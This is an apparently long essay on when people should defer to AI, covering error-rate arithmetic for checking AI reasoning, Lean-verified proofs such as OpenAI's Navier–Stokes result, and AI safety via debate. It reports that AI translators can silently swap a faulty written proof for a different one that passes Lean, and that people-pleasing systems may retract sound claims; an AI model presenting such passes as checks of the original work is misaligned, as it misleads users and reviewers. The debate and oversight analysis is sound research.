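Zagzebski argues that people have to trust their own faculties, because they can't show that those faculties are reliable without using them. Consistency then commits them to trusting others, who have similar faculties. Baril doubts this second step because, on Zagzebski's account, self-trust is rational only in that it spares a person inner conflict, which may give her no reason to trust anyone else. Similarly, somebody who trusted herself in order to earn a cupcake would have no reason to trust a neighbour, however alike their faculties. The argument from similarity looks weaker still for an AI, whose faculties may be very unlike a person's, so the case for deferring to one has to rest on how often it is right.

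In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes and then rejects what he calls AI preemptionism, the case against counting the user's own check. On this view, a user will be right most often if she adopts the verdicts of a system that reliably outperforms her, because weighing them against her own reasons will sometimes lead her to reject a correct one.

Critics reply that an authority may not have considered everything the listener knows. Lange thinks this danger is greater with AI, because a system's general success can lead users to assume it has already considered their reasons. He also describes a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained AI diagnosis and is left with no grounds she understands. According to *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), the thesis is especially implausible when listener and authority already agree, perhaps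 for the same reasons. A mathematician who had proved a theorem would have to stop relying on her proof when she learned that a better mathematician believed the theorem.

Some critics reject only part of the view. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts that an authority's reasons preempt the listener's but thinks Zagzebski's political model can't explain why. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that listeners should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. Lange wants the AI's output to count as one reason among the user's others, but he has the user defer strongly by default and reconsider only in four situations: the question lies outside the system's validated field, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system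 plausibly didn't consider. None of these clearly covers a patient who thinks the assistant has made one mistake about a leaflet they have both read.

### Judging experts without being one

A listener may also be bad at judging whether she has found a mistake. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes this argument about the tests that Goldman and others have offered novices for choosing between experts. Agreement among experts, for example, is good evidence only if they didn't just copy one another. But scientists have to rely on one another a great deal, and how much reliance is healthy varies from field to field, so only an insider can tell whether there is too much. Track records are easier to judge for some tasks than for others. A driver can tell that a mechanic fitted her new brake pads properly, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

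Philosophers call experts who judge questions outside their own field "epistemic trespassers" and treat their judgments as suspect. Levy argues that a novice who judges between experts does much the same thing with less skill, and that knowing she reached a belief this way gives her a reason to distrust it. He accepts that people use Goldman's tests and can gain knowledge from them, but only by extending trust they already have, for instance from a university to the people it employs. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions can apply the same tests just as carefully and still believe the wrong people.

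Levy's argument is about persistent disputes between apparent experts, and a patient doesn't have to settle one to read a number in a leaflet. Levy allows that some records are easy for anyone to understand, and says that disputes about them tend not to last. His argument therefore seems strong against a patient who decides that the assistant has overestimated the risk of bleeding, but weak against one who compares 41 with a printed limit.

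Goldman's point about the blindfolded speaker is a more general reply. What a listener learns about a source can strengthen or defeat her trust in it. She can tell whether someone stating a theorem is a professor she knows or a nine-year-old child without knowing any mathematics. A partial check of an argument can also give her evidence about the source, as long as she allows for her own mistakes.

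### One step, two error rates

Suppose the AI gets 1 per cent of its steps wrong. When the listener checks a wrong step, she notices the error 90 per cent of the time. When she checks a sound step, she thinks she has found an error 5 per cent of the time.

Of 10,000 steps, 100 are wrong, and the listener notices 90 of them. She also doubts 495 of the 9,900 sound steps, so only 90 of the 585 steps she doubts, or about 15 per cent, are wrong. The other 9,415 steps look fine to her, and 10 of them are wrong. So when a step looks fine to her, the chance that it is wrong falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

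If she rejected every step she doubted, she would make 505 mistakes: 495 sound steps rejected and 10 wrong ones accepted. If she accepted every step, she would make only 100. That supports the track-record argument against overruling this AI, but it doesn't mean she should ignore what she found. A listener who weighs an apparent error correctly will still think the step 85 per cent likely to be sound and will accept it if she has to choose. She makes the same 100 mistakes, but she also knows that 90 of them are among the 585 steps she doubted.

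Suppose instead that the AI gets 20 per cent of its 10,000 steps wrong. The same listener notices 1,800 of the 2,000 errors and doubts 400 of the 8,000 sound steps, so about 82 per cent of the steps she doubts are wrong. A step that passes her check has about a 2.6 per cent chance of being wrong. She makes 600 mistakes if she rejects every step she doubts and 2,000 if she accepts everything, so deferring completely to this AI would be a bad policy.

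With her accuracy, an apparent error has an even chance of being real when the AI gets about 5.3 per cent of its steps wrong. This threshold depends on how often she raises false alarms. The table compares her with someone doing a simple sum on paper (with invented rates) and with the experts in the last section who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos.

| Kind of check | Errors noticed / false alarms | AI errs 1%: apparent error is real | AI errs 1%: step is wrong despite a clean check | AI errs 20%: apparent error is real | AI errs 20%: step is wrong despite a clean check |
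|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum on paper | 99% / 0.1% | 91% | 0.01% | Over 99% | 0.2% |
| The listener above | 90% / 5% | 15% | 0.1% | 82% | 2.6% |
| Expert review of video ratings | 44% / 10% | 4% | 0.6% | 52% | 13% |

False alarms add up in a long argument. If a listener checks all 40 steps of a sound argument and has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly doubting each one, she will doubt at least one step 87 per cent of the time. If she rejected every argument containing a step she doubted, she would reject most sound arguments of this length.

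### Does her verdict replace what she saw?

The 15 per cent figure reflects the fact that the step looked wrong to her, but not what she saw in it. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) asks whether people should reason about their own judgments in this way, with the judgment screening off the evidence that led to it. One piece of evidence screens off another if, once you have the first, the second makes no further difference to the conclusion. A suspect's fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they suggest she was at the crime scene, so a detective who already knows she was there learns nothing more about her guilt from them.

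The philosopher Adam Elga holds that two equally reliable people who disagree should give both opinions equal weight. According to Weatherson, this view assumes that people should give their own opinions only as much weight as their record deserves. He discusses an example in which two friends split a restaurant bill and add a 20 per cent tip. One works out that each owes 42 dollars, while the other, who is right just as often, gets 45. On the equal-weight view, the first friend should think the two answers equally likely. But if the bill was 70 dollars, each owes 35 plus a tip of 7, which makes 42. Weatherson thinks it odd to ignore a calculation that settles the question.

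He also argues that the assumption leads to a regress. If a judgment replaces the evidence, a second judgment based on the first should replace the first, and so on without end. Weatherson rejects the reply that a rational person holds only opinions she would still hold after learning that she held them. His example is someone who knows that he is slightly overconfident about baseball. By Weatherson's formula, this person should lower a confidence of 0.75 to 0.73, then lower 0.73 to 0.71, and continue until he reaches 0.5. To meet the requirement, he would have to think every game either certain or a toss-up, even when he knows that one team is much stronger.

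Weatherson's question is about a person's own judgments, but preemption is a parallel claim about an authority's. An AI's verdict can screen off what the listener knows only if the AI had the same information and used it properly. In the earlier example, the patient hadn't told the assistant about an old stomach ulcer, so its verdict couldn't make that fact irrelevant. Conversely, if she has all the evidence for a step and can assess it, as with a sum, the AI's word adds almost nothing.

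His argument seems right about arithmetic, but a listener who has misread a leaflet also feels that she has seen the answer, and she can't always tell which case she is in. She can, however, use the error rate for the kind of check she made instead of an average over all her checks. Someone who has written out a simple sum should use the first row of the table, where an apparent error is very probably real even though the AI is right 99 per cent of the time.

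### When she doesn't know how reliable the AI is

The calculation also assumes that she knows the AI's error rate. She will usually have to take that figure from people who tested the system, and so extend trust in Levy's sense. If she doesn't know it, her own checks can help her estimate it.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the AI gets 1 per cent or 20 per cent of its steps wrong in this field. She would see an apparent error in about 6 per cent of steps at the lower rate and 22 per cent at the higher rate. After one apparent error, the step she doubted is about 68 per cent likely to be wrong, and the chance that the AI has the higher error rate rises from 50 to 79 per cent. A second apparent error, in an unrelated step, raises that chance to 93 per cent. The chance of an error in a step she hasn't checked rises from 10.5 to 16 per cent after one apparent error, but falls only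 to 9.6 per cent after one clean check.

The listener can count her doubt as evidence against the AI without assuming that she is right. Her figures include the chance that she has raised a false alarm, but she would still raise such doubts more often about a less reliable AI. Her reasoning therefore differs from the kind that Elga's rule forbids, in which a person uses the disputed point itself to show that the other side is incompetent.

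Reliability may also vary sharply between tasks that look alike. Suppose one step in twenty is of an unusual kind. If the AI gets 18 per cent of those wrong but only 0.1 per cent of the ordinary ones, its average error rate is still about 1 per cent. An apparent error is then real about 80 per cent of the time in an unusual step and less than 2 per cent of the time in an ordinary one. The average of 15 per cent is correct across all her apparent errors but far off for either kind of step. She can't tell which kind she has from a published test score, and an AI can write both equally fluently.

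### Asking again

When a listener finds an apparent error, she can ask the AI or someone else about it before making a decision. At the 1 per cent error rate, she would ask about 585 of the 10,000 steps. That is six or seven questions for each real error among them, which is little work if a question takes a minute.

How much the patient learns by questioning a step depends on how often the AI withdraws wrong steps and how often it withdraws sound ones. Suppose that, when questioned, it withdraws 90 per cent of its wrong steps and 10 per cent of its sound ones. If it withdraws the step she doubted, the chance that the step was wrong rises from 15 to 62 per cent. If it withdrew 60 per cent of its sound steps instead, the chance would rise only to 21 per cent. These rates are invented, but systems trained to please their users may well withdraw sound steps too readily. She will probably learn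 more by asking for something she can check, such as which paragraph of the leaflet the AI used and which tablet strength that paragraph covers, than by asking whether it is sure.

An independent expert can do better. Suppose a pharmacist notices 95 per cent of errors and doubts only 1 per cent of sound steps. If she also thinks the step is wrong, the chance that it is wrong rises from 15 to about 95 per cent. If she thinks it is sound, the chance falls to 0.9 per cent, close to what it was before the listener's own check. A friend who would misread the leaflet in the same way as the listener would add very little.

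### Stopping, asking or carrying on

A listener's doubt can be a reason not to act yet, even if it is probably mistaken. Before checking a step that has a 1 per cent chance of error, she should act on it unless acting on a wrong step would be more than 99 times as bad as refusing a sound one. If her check then seems to find an error, that threshold drops to 5.5 times. She may therefore reasonably believe that the AI is right and still decline to change a medicine on its advice.

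Weatherson makes a related point with an invented doctor, Helen, who has been on duty for 12 hours. Doctors in the story tend to be too cautious by that stage. Helen thinks a patient probably needs a certain drug, but she could order tests to rule out a dangerous alternative. If she corrected for her likely overcaution, she would skip the tests, which Weatherson considers terrible medical practice. He thinks she should take the cautious action when the evidence about the patient and the evidence about her own reasoning point to different actions. Similarly, in the AI example, the AI's excellent record is a poor reason for the patient to ignore a warning she can see.

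A listener should not accept a step that fails her check if she is very unlikely to have raised a false alarm, as with a sum she has written out and repeated. The same applies if the AI makes errors of this kind much more often than she raises false alarms, or if she knows a relevant fact that it didn't have. If none of this applies but the step matters to what she does, she should ask about it and put off anything expensive or hard to undo until she has an answer. She can mostly discount her doubt if it comes from a judgment she isn't trained to make, the AI has a good record on that kind of question, and little depends on the answer. This is usually the case when a medical claim merely sounds odd to her.

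The patient should ask the assistant about the mismatch. If it points her to a paragraph about her own tablets and the limit there is 45, she misread the leaflet. If the limit is 30, the assistant was wrong, and the leaflet's warning no longer applies to her. The bleeding risk, which she couldn't check, might still be a reason to speak to her doctor, but she now has less reason to take the assistant's word for it.

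## Does a machine-checked proof remove the need for trust?

The listener in the last section sometimes misread a leaflet, so her doubts counted for little against an AI that was nearly always right. In mathematics she can leave the checking to a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof has to be in the program's formal language. Until recently, writing one this way took so much longer than writing an ordinary proof that few people did it, but AI systems can now do much of the translation, called autoformalisation. AI companies mostly use a proof assistant called Lean.

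In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved a famous problem about fluids, and published a Lean version of the proof alongside the paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* concluded that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. How far that is true depends on what Lean checks.

### From a theorem to a certificate

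Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use a small theorem as an example: if x is at least −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0. To prove this in Lean, an author first states it in Lean's language, using the library's definitions of real numbers, powers and "at least". She then gives a proof, for instance by factoring the expression as (x + 1)(x − 1)². When x is at least −1, neither x + 1 nor the square is negative, so their product isn't negative either. She can leave the routine algebra to small search programs called tactics.

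Lean turns a proof into a complete record of elementary steps, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks them one by one. If the author, a tactic or an AI has made a mistake, the record contains a step that the rules don't allow, and the kernel rejects it. So it doesn't matter who produced the proof or how many failed attempts came before it. A listener who can check only ten steps of a 40-step argument has to guess about the rest, whereas the kernel checks every step.

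A reader still has to rely on a few things that Lean's kernel doesn't settle. One is that the proof has no gaps. An author can use the keyword "sorry" to skip a step and fill it in later, or add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. This is easy to detect, because Lean will list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and a skipped step shows up in the list. Anyone can compare the list with the few axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean uses.

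The kernel may also contain a bug, or the computer may malfunction. These risks should worry her least, because the kernel is small, many people use it on all kinds of proofs, and programmers have written independent checkers that can recheck the same record.

The hardest thing to check is that the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that should state that there are infinitely many odd numbers but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Since there are infinitely many primes, the translator may then supply a correct proof, and Lean will accept it.

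An error in a definition is harder to spot. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which the equation x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean's library has a function for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 if the set is empty. Bastounis and colleagues show that a translator can use this function to get n = 0, then prove things about a number that the textbook failed to define. Lean accepts the proofs because the function behaves as defined.

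Some formal theorem statements take much more work to read than others. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Anthropic's recent formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. But the theorem itself says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Someone with school mathematics and an hour's help with the notation could probably read the formal version of that statement. She could not do the same for a theorem about fluids, whose statement depends on how smooth flow, solution and finite energy are defined.

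### Is this knowledge or an experiment?

Philosophers argued about computer proofs long before Lean. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They had reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which took a computer over a month to go through, so nobody could check the work by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who believes the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. Because that premise is about equipment, he concluded that the knowledge was empirical, like the result of an experiment. Burge replied in 1998 that Appel and Haken relied on the computer as someone working through a long proof relies on her memory. In his view, they inferred the theorem from the reasoning that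 the program carried out for them, and they needed no premise about its reliability as long as they had no reason to suspect a fault.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, side with Burge, but they think his answer usually doesn't extend to modern AI. Suppose a mathematician trains a neural network to recognise maps that four colours can cover, and it has never classified one wrongly. She runs it on the 1,834 cases, and it passes all of them. Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each point, since it did what they would have done. The mathematician doesn't know what procedure the network follows, so she can't treat its output as reasoning done on her behalf. She is like someone listening to a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. The network's past success gives her inductive grounds for belief, but Duede and Davey deny that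 this amounts to mathematical knowledge.

Their other, more hopeful claim is that the mathematician can have a priori knowledge of the theorem if the opaque system writes out a proof and a transparent program accepts it, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. The program works the way a human checker would. She would have such knowledge if she checked an ordinary proof herself, and the program does that checking for her.

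The argument works best for people who understand the program. Appel and Haken's program was transparent to them, but someone who has never seen Lean's rules understands Lean no better than she understands the network. If she believes that Lean checks proofs as a mathematician would, it is because others have told her so. By Duede and Davey's own standard, then, two people can look at the same certificate and only one of them gains a priori knowledge from it.

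For the lay listener, though, the label matters less than what her belief depends on. If she has a certificate, she depends on a checker that would have rejected a bad proof whoever wrote it, rather than on the network's report alone. Tymoczko could accept this too. On his view she still needs a premise that a program is reliable, but the program is now a small one that people have tested on a great many proofs.

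### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a flow does not always stay smooth. An internal system had found a flow, a shrinking vortex that spirals inwards, whose speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem at once, and the proof was ready about 88 hours after the first copy started. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version of the proof. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

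A reader still needs to know exactly what was proved. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one would settle it. Statements A and B say that, with no outside force, every smooth flow stays smooth. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D. OpenAI mentions the force, but a reader who hears only that "fluids can blow up" may not realise that the breakdown in this proof depends on a carefully chosen outside force. The certificate would still be valid, but it would not correct her misunderstanding.

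Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct. Pelc thought formal derivations were too long to add to anyone's confidence in a theorem, but this one seems to have done so within a day. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on closely related problems, published three results for which they had Lean proofs and held back a fourth because Lean had not finished verifying it.

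The OpenAI team also published a long paper in ordinary mathematical language, and readers could easily assume that Lean had checked this paper too. Bastounis and colleagues set out to test whether it had.

### Wrong proof in, correct proof out

ChatGPT was asked to translate a faulty proof of the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1 into Lean. The proof squares the wrong factor, claiming that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and it also claims that neither factor is negative when x is at least −1. Both claims are false. At x = 0, the expression is 1 but the product is −1. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation, but ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted.

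A system that translates written proofs into Lean uses the written proof as a guide, runs Lean, and revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. The final test is whether the Lean proof establishes the theorem, so the system still passes if it repairs an error in the written proof or replaces the argument with an easier one. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. The user learns that her theorem is true, and she may take this to mean that her proof was right.

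Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found departures there too. One concerns a lemma about an equation that the proof has to solve. In this equation, F is a given function and the unknown is a function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. In the paper, bounding the derivatives of φ up to order m requires a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorems in the Lean code require a bound up to order m + 5. They are weaker because they assume more about F to reach the same conclusion, so they don't prove the lemma as stated in the paper.

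The Lean proof uses one more derivative than the paper because the two argue differently. Both write F as a sum of waves, and solving for φ may require multiplying the size of a wave by a factor that grows in proportion to its frequency. In the paper, the four extra derivatives shrink each wave by the fourth power of its frequency. The multiplication reduces this to the third power, and in two dimensions any power above the second is enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof sets aside one derivative for the multiplication and then applies a general result that requires four more, for a total of five.

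The written reasoning looks sound at this point, and the Lean proof doesn't need the sharper estimate, so this mismatch doesn't threaten the result. But Lean hasn't verified the lemma in the paper. In a second example, an estimate of the effect of pressure, both the bound and the method differ. The paper uses a published fact about a mathematical operation, while the Lean proof needs only an easier fact. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

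The critics say in a disclaimer that they are not claiming OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They also accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. But they object that the paper has not had the check people thought it had, and say experts should therefore review it like any other. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. It also reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

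That reply is plausible, but anyone who gives it concedes the point. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked one of them, but not the one people can read. Only the readable proof is likely to have what Easwaran calls transferability, which means that its steps alone can convince an expert.

A correct formal proof is some evidence that the written proof is correct, though not a guarantee. Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they write that it gives no information about the written proof's correctness. The translator started from the written proof, and where the Lean version follows it closely, Lean has in effect tested it. A reader who knew which lemmas matched could concentrate on the others. Finding the mismatches seems to take less work than it used to. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described the mismatches in about three minutes each,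 though they say that confirming them by hand was delicate and very time-consuming.

### How hard is a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect problems with translation, based on the definition of a number that turns out not to exist. In the simple example, anyone can see that x + y = n always has a solution. But the definition could use a far more complicated equation, with nine or more unknowns, and then it may be very hard to tell whether the number exists. A faithful translator has to determine this, because it should refuse to translate the definition if the number doesn't exist.

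They prove that no program can get this right for every equation, even with the help of an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. That is the problem of telling whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing showed no program can solve. With more elaborate definitions of the same kind, the task rises without limit through the levels that logicians use to rank unsolvable problems. Informally, they say that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

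The theorem is less alarming than the summary. It concerns a translator that must answer correctly for every possible definition, including ones contrived to make this point, so it implies nothing about how often translators fail on ordinary papers. It also leaves translators a safe option, which is to use the number only once they have a proof that it exists. A translator that does this would get stuck on some good definitions, but it wouldn't present a bad one as sound. Lean's library includes a function that requires such a proof.

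Practical evidence is a better guide to the danger, and some of it is worrying. In spring 2026 Meta said that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the result. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the parts of an algebraic geometry text that the system had proved were exactly those already in Lean's standard library. These comments come from an online discussion and cover only two of the 26 books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection. But the errors had got past Meta's checks, which relied mainly on other AIs comparing the translations with the originals.

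If the translator gets the theorem wrong, the certificate is for a different claim and gives the reader no support for the one she cares about. This is worse than the failure in the Navier–Stokes paper, where the theorem was the right one but the proof had changed.

### Seven hundred manuscripts and a sign error

On 6 October 2026, the day the study by Bastounis and colleagues appeared online, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as a broad range of new results, kept in a public repository with procedures for revising and citing them. They fall into 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. The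 article also reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. The withdrawals left the 719 manuscripts that Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) counts. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

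Techno-Science and Infobae report that about 42 per cent of the main results have been formalised in Lean, a figure Infobae attributes to the repository itself. Fakti cites a company representative who said that about half of the results were released without full verification. The repository's figure is more precise, and it means that well over half of the main results still had no formalisation when Infobae's article appeared at the end of November, nearly eight weeks after the release.

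Proof assistants are made to catch mistakes like sign errors. Had OpenAI tried to formalise the three papers, Lean would have rejected the faulty step. The translator might then have failed, which would have been a warning. Or it might have found another route, as it did with the polynomial, and the theorem would have had a valid certificate even though the paper was still wrong.

We can't infer from the certified results that the others are about as good. A false theorem can't have a certificate if the translator has stated it faithfully, so all the false ones are among the rest. Suppose 10 of every 100 main results are false. The 42 with certificates include none of them, so the other 58 include all 10, and a result without a certificate has a 17 per cent chance of being false. A listener who checks ten lookups likewise learns little about the expert judgements, but here the check itself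 leaves all the false results in the uncertified group.

Experts who looked at the unverified papers were cautious. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most to be correct or fixable but thought that some would contain errors, possibly serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty in his own field, number theory, thought seven relevant, and found only one that Lean had verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

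Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model had failed to solve. This would be useful for judging a result without a certificate, because a reader would like to know how often the model produces a convincing proof of something false. It makes no difference to a certified result, because a correct proof is correct whether it was the model's first attempt or its thousandth. A company therefore can't make a certified result look better than it is by not disclosing its failures.

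### What Lean leaves to other people

A Lean certificate shows only that one formal statement is true, but companies announce much more than that. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, and the same model wrote a Lean certificate for each. Using one model for both tasks doesn't weaken the check, because Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. But Lean can't check OpenAI's claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

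A machine-checked proof also doesn't verify claims about how the result was produced. OpenAI said that nearly every one of the 722 papers came from a single prompt to a single agent, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the work. This doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but an investor or a government official who wants to know what the model can do has to take OpenAI's word for it.

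The table lists what must be right before a reader can accept everything in this kind of announcement, and who can check it.

| What has to be right | Does Lean check it? | Who can check the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Every step from the axioms to the formal theorem | Yes | Anyone who runs Lean again, or an independent checker |
| No skipped steps and no extra axioms | Lean lists them on request | Anyone who knows which axioms are standard |
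| The formal theorem is the one in the announcement | No | A specialist who reads Lean |
| The written paper gives the same argument | No | Specialists, slowly, with some help from AI |
| The result is new and credits earlier work | No | Specialists who know the literature |
| The AI found it in the way the company describes | No | Nobody outside the company, without access to the model |

### What a non-mathematician gains

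A lay reader with a computer and a guide to the commands can check the first two rows herself, but not the third, because she doesn't know enough mathematics to tell whether the formal statement matches the problem. She has to take someone's word for that, and if that person is wrong, the conclusion fails. On the all-or-nothing view of trust, she is no better off than if OpenAI had just told her that it had solved the problem.

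But she now has to trust people about much less. Someone would have to follow more than a hundred pages of difficult analysis to vouch for the written Navier–Stokes proof, but they can vouch for the formal statement by reading a set of definitions and comparing them with the official problem. Many more people can do that, including people outside OpenAI, and they can do it faster and with less risk of error.

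Suppose, using invented figures, that she would give the announcement alone a 60 per cent chance of being right. Lean then accepts the proof, which uses only accepted axioms, and she thinks it 80 per cent likely that the AI stated the theorem faithfully. If the AI misstated it, she gives the claim a 40 per cent chance of being true anyway. Her confidence is then 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.4, or 88 per cent. If independent specialists read and approve the statement, and she becomes 98 per cent sure that it is faithful, her confidence in the claim rises to about 99 per cent.

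This result depends mostly on the 80 per cent figure, which would be far too high for a formalisation like Meta's textbooks. If she put the chance of a faithful statement at 10 per cent, she would end at 46 per cent, below where she began. An attempt at formalisation that goes that badly is itself a reason to trust the source less. She should therefore ask who has read the statement before she asks whether Lean accepted the proof. For Navier–Stokes she has a good answer, because Hansen and his colleagues searched the Lean code for discrepancies, published the ones they found, and still accept that it proves the theorem. They had every reason to report a wrong statement if they had found one.

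Someone who believes a theorem because a machine has checked its proof gets almost none of the understanding that an argument normally gives. If she believes the Navier–Stokes theorem because of its certificate, she can't say what would change if the force were weaker or the fluid thicker, and 13 million lines of Lean wouldn't help her understand Fermat's Last Theorem either. For that understanding she needs the written paper, which Lean hasn't checked, or a mathematician who has understood it.

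There also has to be a certificate for her to check. OpenAI has since announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, but is withholding the text while a committee examines it, so outsiders have nothing to check. Most of what people ask an AI about also has no formal statement. Lean could confirm that the patient's kidney result of 41 is below a limit of 45, but she could see that for herself.

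## Can a rival AI point the listener to the step worth checking?

No program can check advice about medicines A, B and C the way Lean checks a proof, but the patient could ask another AI system to find the weakest step in the advice. Researchers have developed this idea into a procedure called debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge, usually a person, decides which one is right. Neither system can steer the judge towards the steps that are easy to confirm, because its opponent chooses what to dispute.

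### From eight steps to one line in a leaflet

The assistant that recommended C is the adviser, and the other system is the critic. The critic challenges step 8, the claim that nothing else in the patient's case outweighs the reasons for C. She couldn't check this step before. The adviser now has to support it with the smaller claims that none of the warnings in C's leaflet applies to her and that no simpler change, such as a lower dose of A, would work as well.

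The critic disputes the claim about the warnings, because the adviser never asked about the listener's medical history. The adviser then has to make a separate claim about each warning, and the critic picks the claim that she has never had a stomach ulcer. She had one fifteen years ago. She opens C's leaflet, finds the line about ulcers, and sees that the advice was wrong.

If she had picked a step at random, she would have had a one-in-eight chance of landing on step 8, and she wouldn't have known how to check it. The critic chose that step and made the adviser break it up until one piece concerned something she knew. The critic also exposed an omission by noticing that the adviser hadn't asked, which it could do without knowing about the ulcer.

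Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this procedure for training AI systems. Two systems debate many questions, and each is rewarded when the judge decides in its favour. The paper illustrates how far the splitting can go with the example of counting primes. Suppose one system, Alice, claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She also has to say how many there are up to 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is committed to 74 between 501 and 1,000, where there are only 73. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half, and she has to split it in turn. After about ten rounds she is defending the claim that a single number, say 951, is prime. The judge finds that 951 is divisible by 3, so Bob wins. A false count up to a million would take about twenty rounds.

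In a 40-step argument with one error, ten random checks miss the error three times out of four. A critic that knows where the error is can expose it with one challenge. If the critic lies and disputes a sound step, the judge finds nothing wrong with the step and the critic loses. This assumes that the judge can assess the disputed claim. Irving and colleagues base their proposal for AI debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this is true.

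A judge may not need to understand every word of a debate. One proposed example is a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied, that comes down to whether "the free functor" is unique. Both sides accept that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. But she has checked only the inference, and she accepts the three premises because neither side disputes them.

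The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" compared chosen checks with random ones. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate version, two systems that could see the whole image took turns revealing the six pixels, the first arguing for the right digit and the second for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake any. Requiring the second system to commit to one wrong digit at the start made a large difference. The right digit won 88.9 per cent of the time with that rule and 74.4 per cent without it.

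### When neither side can find the error

A critic may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten more, and he still can't tell which of them, if any, contains a factor.

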